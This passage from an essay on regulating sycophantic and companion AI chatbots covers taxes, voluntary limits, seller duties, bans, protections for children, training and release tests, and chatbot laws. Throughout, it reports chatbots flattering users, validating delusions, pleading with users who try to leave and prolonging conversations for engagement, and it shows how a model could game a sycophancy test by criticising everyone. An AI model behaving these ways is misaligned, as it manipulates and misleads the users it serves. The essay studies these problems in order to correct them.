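Call the tax t. It makes an unbiased person undervalue the app by t, and it leaves a biased person overvaluing it by 10 − t. For any tax between $0 and $10, the surplus is

250 − 1.25 × [t² + (10 − t)²]

which is highest at t = 5. A $10 tax would fully correct the biased half but price out every unbiased user, and the surplus would fall back to $125.

The best uniform tax equals the average bias of the people whose choices it changes. At a price of $15, the users on the verge of leaving are half unbiased users, who get $15 of value, and half biased users, who expect $15 of value but get $5, so their average bias is $5. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, add the cost of any harm to others. They also stress that the tax should reflect how much buyers underestimate the harm to themselves, which may be much less than the harm itself. A user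 who knows that late nights with an AI companion reduce his sleep, and takes this into account, doesn't need a tax to correct his choice.

If heavy users barely respond to the price and casual users leave quickly, a tax might drive away four unbiased people for every biased one. The best tax would then be $2, the average bias of the people it sways, even though the average across all users is still $5. Allcott and colleagues made this point in 2012 about combining several measures, each of which may sway different people.

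Biased users also pay most of the tax, $187.50 of the $250 it raises in the example. If the government returns the money equally to all 100 people, the biased half gets back only $125. They still end up $31.25 better off than with no policy, because fewer of them buy an app that isn't worth its cost. But if the government wasted the revenue, the 100 people would be $62.50 worse off in total than if the app didn't exist.

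Research on sugary drinks shows that a tax can help even the group that pays most. Poorer Americans drink more of them, but they also overvalue them more, by about 1.1 cents an ounce compared with 0.8 cents among the richest. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the best tax is 1 to 2 cents an ounce and that it would benefit the average household at every income level, but nobody has comparable figures for chatbots.

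### When the app is free

Many chatbots are free, so there is no price for a tax to raise, and users might barely notice a small hourly charge.

A tax on the company can be far smaller than the $1.09 an hour that researchers estimated for phone apps, because it only has to change how the company designs its product. Suppose an extra hour of chat brings in 8 cents of advertising and costs 5 cents to provide. A tax of 4 cents an hour would make that hour unprofitable, so the company would have no reason to prolong conversations. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a tax on capturing attention, arguing that it would encourage platforms to change their design while leaving users free to choose.

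It is hard to decide what to tax. A tax on hours of use would apply equally to an hour of practising French and an hour of an AI girlfriend pleading with the user, and the company might respond by limiting both. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a tax on tokens and a tax on surveillance advertising, along with many others intended to raise revenue or check companies' power. A token tax would fall heavily on long documents and computer code but hardly at all on flattery, since a phrase like "brilliant plan" is only a few tokens. A tax on advertising would come closer to targeting the reason companies prolong conversations, but it wouldn't affect a companion app funded by subscriptions.

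### What regulators don't know

To set the best tax, a regulator has to know b and whose behaviour the tax will change. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue at length in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) that regulators lack this kind of knowledge. Expert intuition about AI can't replace measurement. In Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, senior researchers were about as likely as their colleagues to mispredict the effect of sycophantic advice.

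In the example, a $5 tax adds $62.50 to the surplus if half of users have a $10 bias, but reduces it by $62.50 if nobody has any bias. A $1 tax adds $22.50 in the first case and reduces the surplus by only $2.50 in the second. An uncertain regulator can therefore start with a low tax and raise it only if measurements of b justify it.

Optional limits and accurate information are safer still, because people without a bias can ignore them and lose little. A ban is the riskiest choice, because it takes away everything unbiased users gain from the product. *Little Brother Is Watching* (2009) adds that officials may share the public's biases, follow their own interests or give in to lobbyists. This is a reason to prefer simple measures with few exemptions, as large companies would be well placed to lobby for exemptions.

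### Bargains with oneself

Whitman (2006), in *Against the New Paternalism*, objects to the idea behind internality taxes. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that externalities run in both directions. Restricting flights, for example, protects an airport's neighbours but harms the airport and its passengers. Similarly, sending someone to bed protects their future self, who has to get up tomorrow, but deprives their present self, who is enjoying tonight's conversation.

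In Whitman's example, many people prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. They could become consistent by always waiting for the larger sum or by never waiting. Whitman argues that economists have no basis for favouring the patient option.

He also argues that people already strike bargains with themselves, in three ways:

- **Keeping a rule.** A man never opens the app after eleven, because he knows that one exception would lead to others.
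- **Dividing up the time.** He talks to the chatbot as much as he likes at weekends and never on work nights.
- **Making a trade.** He skips tonight's chat and buys himself an album as a reward.

A tax can upset a working bargain between a person's present and future selves. Whitman imagines a Twinkie, a snack cake, that gives $5 of pleasure now and does $4 of damage later. Without a tax, the person eats it, because the future self would offer no more than $4 to prevent it. A $1.50 tax reduces the present self's gain to $3.50, so the future self can now outbid the present one, and the Twinkie goes uneaten even though the pleasure is worth more than the damage.

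Whitman is partly right that trusting people's plans over their impulses means taking sides. It is a value judgement, and workaholics and misers show that plans can be too strict. But someone planning next week can weigh both the pleasure of a late chat and the tiredness that follows, while at one in the morning the pleasure is much easier to feel than the tiredness to come. This gives some reason to trust the plan, though a weaker one if the person never enjoys the free time they planned for.

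Researchers can test whether the rules people set for themselves are enough. The phone users in *Digital Addiction* were already free to set such rules, yet the study's limits cut their use by 16%. A tax based on the bias that remains after people set their own rules would avoid counting the same problem twice, although people might relax those rules once the tax addressed part of the problem.

Whitman's argument is about conflicts within a person, and he explicitly sets aside mistakes caused by poor information. The baker had no such conflict, because she believed in her plan both when she asked about it and the next morning. The critique therefore has some force against taxing companion apps but little against correcting false beliefs. It is no objection to commitment devices, which help people enforce bargains with themselves. It even suggests a reason to restrict sellers, since a man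 whose rule is to stop at eleven has a harder time keeping it if the chatbot answers his goodbye by hinting at a secret.

### Information, defaults and voluntary limits

Information helps only if people take it in and care about it. *Sin Taxes* describes lightbulb experiments in which clear figures on running costs made shoppers somewhat more likely to choose efficient bulbs, but the effect was too small to justify banning the old ones. In another experiment, information about fuel economy did not change which cars people bought. If information removes only part of a bias, a smaller tax can correct some of the rest. In the example, if information halves the bias, the best tax is $2.50, and the two measures together bring the surplus to $234.38.

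A default can change behaviour without anyone reading a warning. For example, a companion app might stop after an hour unless the user has chosen a different limit. Allcott and colleagues, in their brief on social media, suggest requiring platforms either to prompt users to set limits or to apply a default limit that users can change or turn off. Most platforms and devices already offer similar tools, but few people use them. In the researchers' experiment, 89% of people used the limits when they were guided through the process.

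A limit that people can't change may block a conversation they have good reason to continue, and they may then abandon the tool. A limit they can override instantly does little, and most limits built into Apple and Google phones work this way. The researchers tried making people wait two, five or 20 minutes before continuing. Even a short delay might work if temptation fades quickly, because after a pause people are less tempted by the next minute when they decide about the next hour. The researchers are still investigating how long the delay should be.

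In the example, a commitment device that removes the bias of everyone who adopts it would produce as much surplus as the best tax if half of the biased users adopted it, and it would not make unbiased users worse off. If only 11% of biased users adopted it, the surplus would be $138.75.

That 11% comes from *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with about 4,500 pawnshop borrowers in Mexico City. Borrowers leave gold as security and forfeit it if they don't repay in time. On average they put their chance of getting it back at 92%, but 44% of loans end in default. One group got the usual flexible contract. A second had to pay in monthly instalments, with a small fee for paying late. A third could choose between the two, and only 11% chose instalments.

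Compulsory instalments cut borrowers' financial costs by 19% on average, and people who would not have chosen them also benefited. The researchers estimate that only about 1% of borrowers would have paid more as a result. These figures measure only money. Borrowers may also value flexibility, but they would have to be implausibly impatient for that alone to explain why they didn't choose instalments. A likelier explanation, though the experiment doesn't prove it, is that they are overconfident about repaying and so see no need for protection against default.

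DiTraglia and colleagues contrast this with a study of American payday loans. Those borrowers predicted their future borrowing fairly accurately, and the study concluded that banning the loans was unlikely to help them.

The phone users in *Digital Addiction* were more like the payday borrowers, so voluntary limits should suit many people who spend too long with an AI companion. The pawnshop borrowers are a closer comparison for someone who believes a flattering answer, so helping that person requires changing the product.

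### Duties on the seller

Sellers may not make that change voluntarily. The instalment contract reduced the pawnshop's profit per borrower by an estimated 12–19%, and no other pawnshop in the city offered such a contract. In the app example, removing the bias would cut the number of customers from 75 to 50.

One option is a duty of loyalty like the one a trustee owes. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that AI developers should owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, a company could not put engagement, retention or revenue ahead of users' welfare when designing a product. This makes the company responsible because it knows most about the design and can change it most cheaply. If the app's design causes the whole $10 bias, removing that bias brings the surplus to $250.

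But a cautious seller might remove things that people rightly value. Suppose it eliminates the bias but makes the app so cold that it is worth $2 less to everyone. Forty people would then buy it, gaining $4 each on average, or $160 in total. If the app were worth $3 less, 35 people would buy it and gain $3.50 each on average, or $122.50 in total, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. A duty that is too vague may have this effect, because a seller that can't tell which kinds of warmth are allowed may remove them all.

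Clearer rules raise another problem because officials have to decide what counts as flattery or unhealthy attachment. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* reports that critics call the proposal an "Orwellian" system of censorship. Some users want emotional intimacy, and they are not necessarily making a mistake just because an official finds that sad.

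Lists of banned features are more precise but can go beyond the evidence. According to IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026), a bill to protect minors names typing bubbles, avatars and the use of personal information from earlier conversations as potentially addictive. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory barely changed how adults felt about a chatbot. Memory may affect children differently, but the bill would restrict a useful feature before anyone knows whether it does.

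JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, recommends regulating design features instead of content and reviewing the effects of laws once they are in force. If a review found typing bubbles harmless, legislators could drop them from the list of regulated features.

Officials can also regulate some flattery without judging what is true. They could require a chatbot to give the same assessment of a business plan whether the user says the plan is their own or a rival's. Officials could check this without knowing whether the sales forecasts are realistic. A rule against emotional appeals after a user says goodbye would also be fairly easy to apply. The objection about officials defining flattery applies much less to these rules than to a rule against excessive praise. A general duty of loyalty falls somewhere in between, because a judge would have to decide which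 replies serve the user.

### When a ban is worth its cost

A ban does badly in the example because 50 of the 75 buyers benefit from the app. The size of the bias alone doesn't change this. If all 100 people had a $10 bias, no policy and a ban would both produce zero surplus, but a $10 tax would produce $250.

A ban makes sense when the product is bad for nearly everyone. Suppose the original app also does each user $5 of harm that nobody notices. With no policy, the 75 buyers would together lose $250, so a ban would be much better. The best tax, $15, would produce a surplus of only $31.25, which might not cover the cost of collecting the tax. If the unnoticed harm were $10, nobody would gain from the app and no tax could do better than a ban.

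Companion chatbots don't seem to fit that description for adults. A lonely man for whom the app is truly worth $19 gains $9 a month, all of which he would lose under a ban. The trials described earlier found no lasting average benefit, but they mostly recruited people who hadn't sought out a companion. In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) wants strong regulation but cites a study of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports can't show what would have happened without Replika, but they are a reason not to assume that the loss from a ban would be small.

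Even the $5 tax would price out unbiased people for whom the app is worth between $10 and $15, and some of them may be lonely. Voluntary limits and a ban on manipulative goodbyes would let them keep using the companion. On present evidence, the objection about lonely adults is therefore enough reason to reject a general ban, and it is also a reason to keep any tax low.

Rare catastrophes change the calculation because an average can hide them. Suppose an app causes one death for every million users, and a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. The expected harm is $10 per user, enough to justify a ban in the example if users ignored that harm. At one death per ten million users, the expected harm would be only $1. Trials are too small to tell these rates apart.

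A tax is a poor remedy for this kind of harm. The $5 tax in the example reduces the number of users by a third, so it would prevent at most about a third of the deaths if everyone faced the same risk. It would prevent fewer if the people most at risk were the most attached to the chatbot, and so the least likely to quit. Rules about how a chatbot must respond to someone in crisis address the danger directly and take little away from other users.

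Bernstein proposes treating companion chatbots more like medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has adequate safeguards, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. For products already on the market, regulators could order a recall until the company has fixed them. In other industries most recalls are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that the power to order one makes companies test more carefully. A recall would cost less than a permanent ban if companies could fix their products quickly. But approval could delay useful products, and tests before launch would still miss very rare harms, so regulators would also need reports after launch.

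### When the users are children

Voluntary limits may do little for adolescents, whose long-term preferences are still forming. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may show little interest in limiting their own social media use. A tax may not affect them either if a parent pays or the app is free.

Parents can set limits for their children. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) favours easy-to-use parental controls for time, privacy and content. It also criticises features such as daily login rewards, because children may not realise that these manipulate them. Bernstein replies that minors routinely get round parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. She would keep human-like AI companions away from minors until companies prove them safe.

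The objections to paternalism are weaker for an age limit, because parents and schools already overrule many of children's choices, the limit is temporary, and adults could keep the product. But some isolated teenagers would lose a source of comfort, others would move to less regulated apps, and adults might have to prove their age. Allcott and colleagues say it is unclear whether no social media use at all is better for young people than unregulated use.

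Removing the features most likely to exploit children has fewer of these drawbacks. A 14-year-old could still ask a chatbot for help with homework or talk about a bad day, but the chatbot couldn't offer rewards for staying longer or beg the child not to leave. If trials or injury reports showed that companion chatbots without these features still harmed most of their teenage users, the case for an age limit would be much stronger.

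## What developers can change, and how to check that it worked

A developer that wants, or is legally required, to stop a chatbot from exploiting its users must decide what to train the model towards and how, which settings to leave to users, and what to build around the conversation. It must then check whether any of these choices helped.

### Choosing what to optimise

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one easily available mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They would keep immediate approval as the target for tasks such as coding and summarising, but the baker's lease summary is a reason to be careful even with those tasks.

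One example of what immediate approval misses is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply, and most raters would like it. After weeks of such replies, the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship, but no rating of a single reply would show that.

Asking for ratings a few days later is the smallest change, though it misses users who never realise that the advice was bad. Measuring well-being over weeks could catch more, but it's hard to trace a change in someone's life to one reply among hundreds. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a usable training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

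- Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to see another person's side. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict outcomes that matter.
- Train a second model to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out, and reward the chatbot when the prediction improves.
- Compare whole conversations and favour the ones that users regret less. This is the most direct method, but the developer has to collect outcomes over time.

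If the prediction method rewards each reply by the change in the second model's prediction, the chatbot earns nothing just for prolonging the conversation. Suppose the second model predicts a 50% chance of a good outcome when the conversation starts, and 60%, 45% and 70% after the next three replies. The replies earn +10, −15 and +25, or 20 in total, which is the difference between the last prediction and the first. Ten more replies that leave the prediction at 70% earn nothing. But the developer still has to decide what a good outcome is, and if the second model learns from users' later ratings, it will also learn any mistakes users make in those ratings.

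Anderson and colleagues propose collecting a minimum of data on long-term outcomes from users who opt in. Critics may object that these outcomes are too noisy and too private to train on. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult, but point out that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also affect users' lives and which nobody audits. Users who opt in may not be typical, though, and those in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer.

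### Training the model

A developer can start by writing down how the model should behave. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage against optimising for "immediate approval" and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. In the terms of the first section, OpenAI wants the model to consider the user's true value v as well as the decision value d, without acting on its own guess at v.

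In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic similarly says that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to the test for an internality.

Rules like these work only as well as models are trained to follow them. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. The case of an angry email is fairly easy, but it's harder to know what to do for someone who, after careful thought, still wants to hear only encouragement.

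A developer can also penalise agreement during training, as Shapira and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, eleven of twenty raters preferred an answer that endorsed an inflated sales forecast, which gave endorsements a scoring advantage of about 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from the score of every endorsement would stop training from making endorsements more frequent, but the model would still endorse bad forecasts half the time, as it did before training. Subtracting 0.4 would reverse the advantage, and training at a strength of 10 would then cut endorsements to 12%.

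It is difficult to penalise only unwarranted agreement. Suppose raters also prefer responses that endorse a sound forecast, by eleven to nine, and the scoring system can't distinguish it from a bad one. The same penalty would make the model endorse the sound forecast only 12% of the time too.

Filtering the feedback is simpler. A company could train on thumbs-up ratings for code, which users can check by running it, and leave out ratings of advice about their own relationships. It should still read the ratings it leaves out, since they can reveal problems its tests miss.

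Another approach is to target the model's assumptions about the user. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state these assumptions, such as whether the user wanted objectivity. The assumptions were linked to how sycophantic the replies were, and the researchers used them to reduce sycophancy. But replies were more sycophantic when the model assumed the user wanted objectivity, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Developers should therefore test even a sensible-sounding fix before relying on it.

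### What to set by default and what to let users choose

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does as it is told, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections by citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. Providers would disclose what they had optimised each role for.

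This answers much of the worry about paternalism, but an optional mode helps only the people who switch to it. In the choice experiment described earlier, 54.6% picked the flattering chatbot. Anderson and colleagues say the ordinary default can stay. This seems to be the weakest part of their proposal, because people with false beliefs, like the baker, see no reason to switch.

Developers would do better to let users choose a chatbot's tone but not which facts it mentions. A user planning a new shop could ask for a gushing chatbot or a dry one, and either would mention the winter cash shortage that threatens the shop. Users might lose little that they care about, since Rathje and colleagues found that people mainly enjoy the validation. Someone who wants only the case in favour could still ask for it, and the chatbot could label it as one-sided.

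OpenAI's new Spec partly makes this division. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules, that style should now follow users' preferences more closely, and that OpenAI added a principle about supporting users' own understanding and decisions. But users and developers can change most of the Spec's rules, which are only defaults, so a company building a companion app on OpenAI's models may have much freedom to make it more flattering.

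A user may switch the coach off on impulse during an argument with it, so a developer could let people override it immediately for a single reply but delay a permanent change until the next day.

### What to add to the product

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Six months later it began showing ads, which gave it more to gain from long sessions. Character.AI announced in December 2024 that it would notify users who had spent an hour on the app. In October 2025 it said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s and limit them to two hours a day until then.

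A break reminder gives people information and a moment to think. It should help someone who has lost track of time, but do less for someone who knows it is one in the morning and wants to keep going. For that user, limits set in advance, like those in *Digital Addiction*, would probably work better. A developer could test both by randomly giving some users a reminder and others a limit, then comparing their sleep, minutes in the app and total screen time, since people may move to other apps.

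Neither measure depends on the topic of conversation. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a well-being mode should also detect patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, lost sleep, or dependence on the chatbot for ordinary decisions. It could slow the conversation down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. It would be more insistent or suggest outside help only if that failed.

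The first response to a flagged conversation should be gentle, because when serious problems are rare, most flags can be wrong. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is going badly wrong, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it will flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 others, so only about one flag in 23 is correct. Asking "Have you talked to anyone else about this?" does little harm to people flagged by mistake, but ending their conversations would harm them. The monitoring itself also reduces users' privacy, especially if the company keeps the results or uses them to sell things.

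Referring users to other people is useful in ordinary conversations as well as in crises. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot has heard only one side, so it could suggest asking a friend who knows both. Developers would have to check whether users follow such suggestions, because people can easily learn to skip a stock sentence at the end of every answer.

Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting such additions. A reminder after an hour of flattery, for example, doesn't undo the flattery's effect. Some developers may hope to rely on the additions alone because they are quicker to change than the model.

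### Whether fixes work, and what happens to warmth

Simulations suggest that simple instructions can have a large effect. Georgia Tech researchers reported in October 2026 that telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut its validation of delusions by 73.8% in one simulation. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations, with matched versions in which the user was either distressed and deluded or only distressed. Having a model assess the situation before it replied, with explicit guidance about delusions, lowered its scores for confirming delusions and for enabling harm.

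However, the effect may not last through a conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models partway through simulated conversations to be honest, or told them that their engagement had made the user more confident. The models pushed back, then returned to affirming the user's claims within a few turns. They criticised the same claims correctly outside the conversation, so they did not lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier agreement outweighs a brief correction, but hasn't tested this. The experiments were small, and most used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

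Companies' choices seem to make a difference. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis and compared how several chatbots responded. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model de-escalated the conversation.

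A company that makes a chatbot friendlier may unintentionally make it less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They rewrote answers to sound warmer and trained five models on them. The rewriting instructions said to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail. Even so, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

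The models became less accurate even though the facts in the training examples stayed the same. This may be because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and a model that learns the first habit from human text also learns the second. A developer who changes only a chatbot's tone should therefore retest its accuracy.

Training a chatbot to be warm "can" reduce its accuracy, as the paper's later, more cautious title puts it, but the result doesn't show that every warm chatbot must be inaccurate. In *Lost in Delusion*, the risk came from combining validation of the user's emotions with acceptance of the delusion, not from validation itself. Clinicians treating psychosis already try to keep the two apart by taking the patient's fear seriously without agreeing that the neighbours are spying on him.

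Users may not reward a chatbot for making this distinction. Rehani and colleagues found that readers who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic consistently rated it as more empathetic too. If people partly mean "it agreed with me" when they call a chatbot empathetic, a successful fix will lower its empathy score even if its tone stays just as kind. A company that refuses to release any model with a lower score would reject the fix.

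### A release check

The basic test asks the same question twice and changes only what the user appears to think. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses tests of this kind, one of which measures how far a model favours an idea because it belongs to the user. To apply it to business plans, a developer could take 500 plans, each with an inflated sales forecast, and submit every plan once as the user's own and once as a competitor's. Suppose the results are as follows:

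| Does the chatbot point out the inflated forecast? | Number of plans |
|---|---|
| Both times | 330 |
| Only when the plan is a competitor's | 70 |
| Only when the plan is the user's own | 20 |
| Neither time | 80 |

The chatbot catches the problem in 400 competitors' plans (80%) and 350 of the users' own (70%), a gap of 10 percentage points. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so some of the 90 changes mean nothing. But if ownership made no difference, they should split about evenly, 45 to 45, and not 70 to 20. The standard error of the gap is

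√(70 + 20 − 50²/500) ÷ 500 = 1.8 percentage points,

where 50 is the difference between 70 and 20. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true gap probably lies between 6 and 14 points. To measure it to within one point, the developer would need about 7,000 plans, which is a modest number for an automated test.

Tests for sycophancy should vary their wording, including who is credited with the wrong answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly and adds a sentence crediting a wrong answer to the user, a friend, an expert or a reference work. A model that gives way to "a friend thought it was B" as readily as to "I believe it's B" is easily swayed rather than flattering the user, and it may need a different fix.

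In some tests, the user should also argue for a wrong answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong suggestions lowered models' performance by 7% and 11% on average in two versions of the test, and by 34% when they came with a mistaken solution written by another model. Some of the best reasoners were highly vulnerable to these solutions, so developers can't assume that a more capable model needs less testing.

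A short test can also miss what builds up over a long conversation, as *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out. The developer should therefore repeat the paired questions after, say, 50 or 100 messages of friendly conversation and check whether the gap has grown. Real conversations are better for this than invented ones. Stanford researchers built *DelusionEval* (2026) from 589 conversation histories of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. It tests how a new model would continue those conversations. The sample is too small to represent all users and leaves out people whose conversations went well, but it does test models in situations that have actually occurred.

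The paired test shows whether a chatbot treats users' plans differently, but not how critical it should be. To decide that, the developer needs answers from people. An experienced lender, for example, could review a sample of the plans without knowing who wrote them. For quarrels, Meng's exchange with Cheng and colleagues shows that the choice of people matters, so the developer should decide beforehand whether the chatbot is meant to resemble a neutral outsider or a supportive friend, and publish that choice with the result.

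Finally, the developer has to ask users how things turned out. It could randomly assign users to the old or new version and ask them a month later whether they regret a decision they discussed with it. If 20% of those with the old version do, the developer would need about 2,600 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 17%. If one person in ten answers, that means asking 26,000 people in each group, which is easy for a large company but may be impossible for a small one. The developer should also compare who answered in each group, since people annoyed by the new version may have left.

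Anderson and colleagues recommend that providers rerun the same tests after every major update. The GPT-4o episode supports this, because each change in that update had looked beneficial on its own.

### How a fix can fail

A chatbot can pass the paired test by criticising everyone. Developers can catch this by adding plans that have no serious flaw. The table gives four invented versions of a chatbot.

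| Version | Catches the flaw in the user's plan | Catches the flaw in a competitor's plan | Gap | Finds fault with a sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 5% |
| Good fix | 80% | 80% | 0 | 5% |
| Flatters everyone | 70% | 70% | 0 | 5% |
| Criticises everyone | 90% | 90% | 0 | 40% |

The gap alone doesn't distinguish between the last three. Suppose 250 of every 1,000 plans are flawed. The good fix gives 200 correct warnings and about 38 false ones, so 84% of its warnings are right. The chatbot that criticises everyone gives 225 correct warnings and 300 false ones, so only 43% are right, and users would have good reason to ignore it. A chatbot can even get a better sycophancy score by behaving this way. Rehani and colleagues' scale gives a lower score to a chatbot that disagrees with the user and questions their assumptions, whether or not the user is right.

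Coldness is harder to spot, because users who complain about it may actually miss being agreed with. The developer can tell the two complaints apart by asking people to rate the same verdict written in a kind tone and in a curt one. If they accept the kind version, the new model's tone needs work but its judgement doesn't. If they dislike both, they object to the verdict. The developer should also find out where departing users go, since someone who moves to a more flattering rival is no better off.

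Flattery may also shift from praise to the choice of facts. Suppose there are five good arguments for opening a second shop and five against. The chatbot mentions four in favour and two against when told that the user is keen, but two in favour and four against when told that the user has doubts. A reviewer who reads only one of these answers will probably approve it. Developers should compare the two answers whenever a measure of praise or fawning falls sharply, because removing compliments is much easier than balancing the evidence.

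Finally, every score could improve without users' lives getting better. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. Figures like these describe only the replies, so they can't be used to judge whether anyone made better decisions. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being didn't improve.

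If a follow-up finds no change, the developer should first check whether enough people answered to detect one. With only 200 respondents in each group, a fall in regret from 20% to 17% would be too small to distinguish from chance. If the sample was large enough, either the flattery was doing little harm or the fix left the harmful part in place. To tell which, it would help to compare the AI's answers with and without the fix for missing facts, and to look at heavy users separately, because an average can hide their results.

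## Laws and lawsuits aimed at harm to users

Laws may force developers to make some of these changes. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), the study for Virginia's legislature, more than 30 American states considered almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July. Deaths among young users prompted the earliest of these laws, which deal more with crises and children than with flattery.

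Every measure is based on an assumption about why users come to harm. A law designed for users who don't know what a chatbot is doing will do little for people who do know and want more of it.

| Measure | Problem it assumes | Main requirement | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Ignorance and inattention | Companion chatbots must give notice that they aren't human, at the start and every three hours, and refer suicidal users to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
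| California's SB 243 | Ignorance and inattention | Notice if a user could be misled; for children, break reminders every three hours and no sexually explicit material; crisis referrals | $1,000 per violation, or the actual loss if higher | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Ignorance | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Applies since August 2026 |
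| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Applies since February 2025 |
| Australia's online safety code | Children can't choose safely | Services that could produce harmful content must assess the risk and, if it is high, check users' ages | Up to about A$50 million | Adopted in 2025 |
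| New York's S 9051 | Children can't choose safely | No companion chatbots for under-18s | Up to $25,000 per violation | Legislature passed it in June 2026; becoming law takes the governor's approval |
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Children can't choose safely | No AI companions for under-18s, and age checks for users | Up to $100,000 | Senators introduced it in October 2025 |

### Disclosure and reminders

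A notice that a chatbot isn't human helps only people who are confused about that or have forgotten it. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, point out that people can respond emotionally and strongly to a chatbot even when they are fully aware of what it is. They still support such notices, because they take little effort and may help some users. The test of a banner by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues gives little reason to expect notices to do more than that.

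The three-hour interval is also long. A man who talks to an AI companion for two hours every night spends 14 hours a week on it without triggering a reminder. JCOTS suggests reminding all users every two hours and showing them a summary of their use at the end of each session. The two-hour reminder would barely reach him either. The summary looks more useful for inattention, because it would show him how much he uses the companion, which he probably hasn't added up.

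The rules on suicidal users have a different purpose and don't depend on what users know about chatbots. California also requires companies to publish their procedures for these cases and to report each year how many users they referred to crisis services.

How a law defines the systems it covers may matter as much as what it requires. New York's law excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for" tasks such as research or improving efficiency, while California's excludes only systems "used only for" such tasks. According to Fraser and colleagues, California's law therefore appears to cover ChatGPT, but it isn't clear that New York's does. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, far more people had turned to general assistants for company than to products designed for it, so New York's wording could exclude most use of AI for company. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping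 write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have sought wording in state laws that would exempt some of their key products.

The two states also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general enforces that state's law, although Fraser and colleagues write that victims can sue under both. A Californian who suffers an injury can sue the company directly, but few people will do so over harm such as a month of late nights.

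### Limits on use and rules about leaving

Usage limits are based on the assumption that people know what they want but have trouble sticking to it. The New York and California laws set no such limits for adults. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 come closer. They would require companies to prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use and to give them an easy way to leave. They would also forbid companies to stop users from leaving, or to make dependence or the replacement of social life a design goal.

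JCOTS recommends a similar rule that ending a chat or deleting an account must not be harder than staying. This rule might cover the hints and pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and an inspector could check compliance by repeating their audit.

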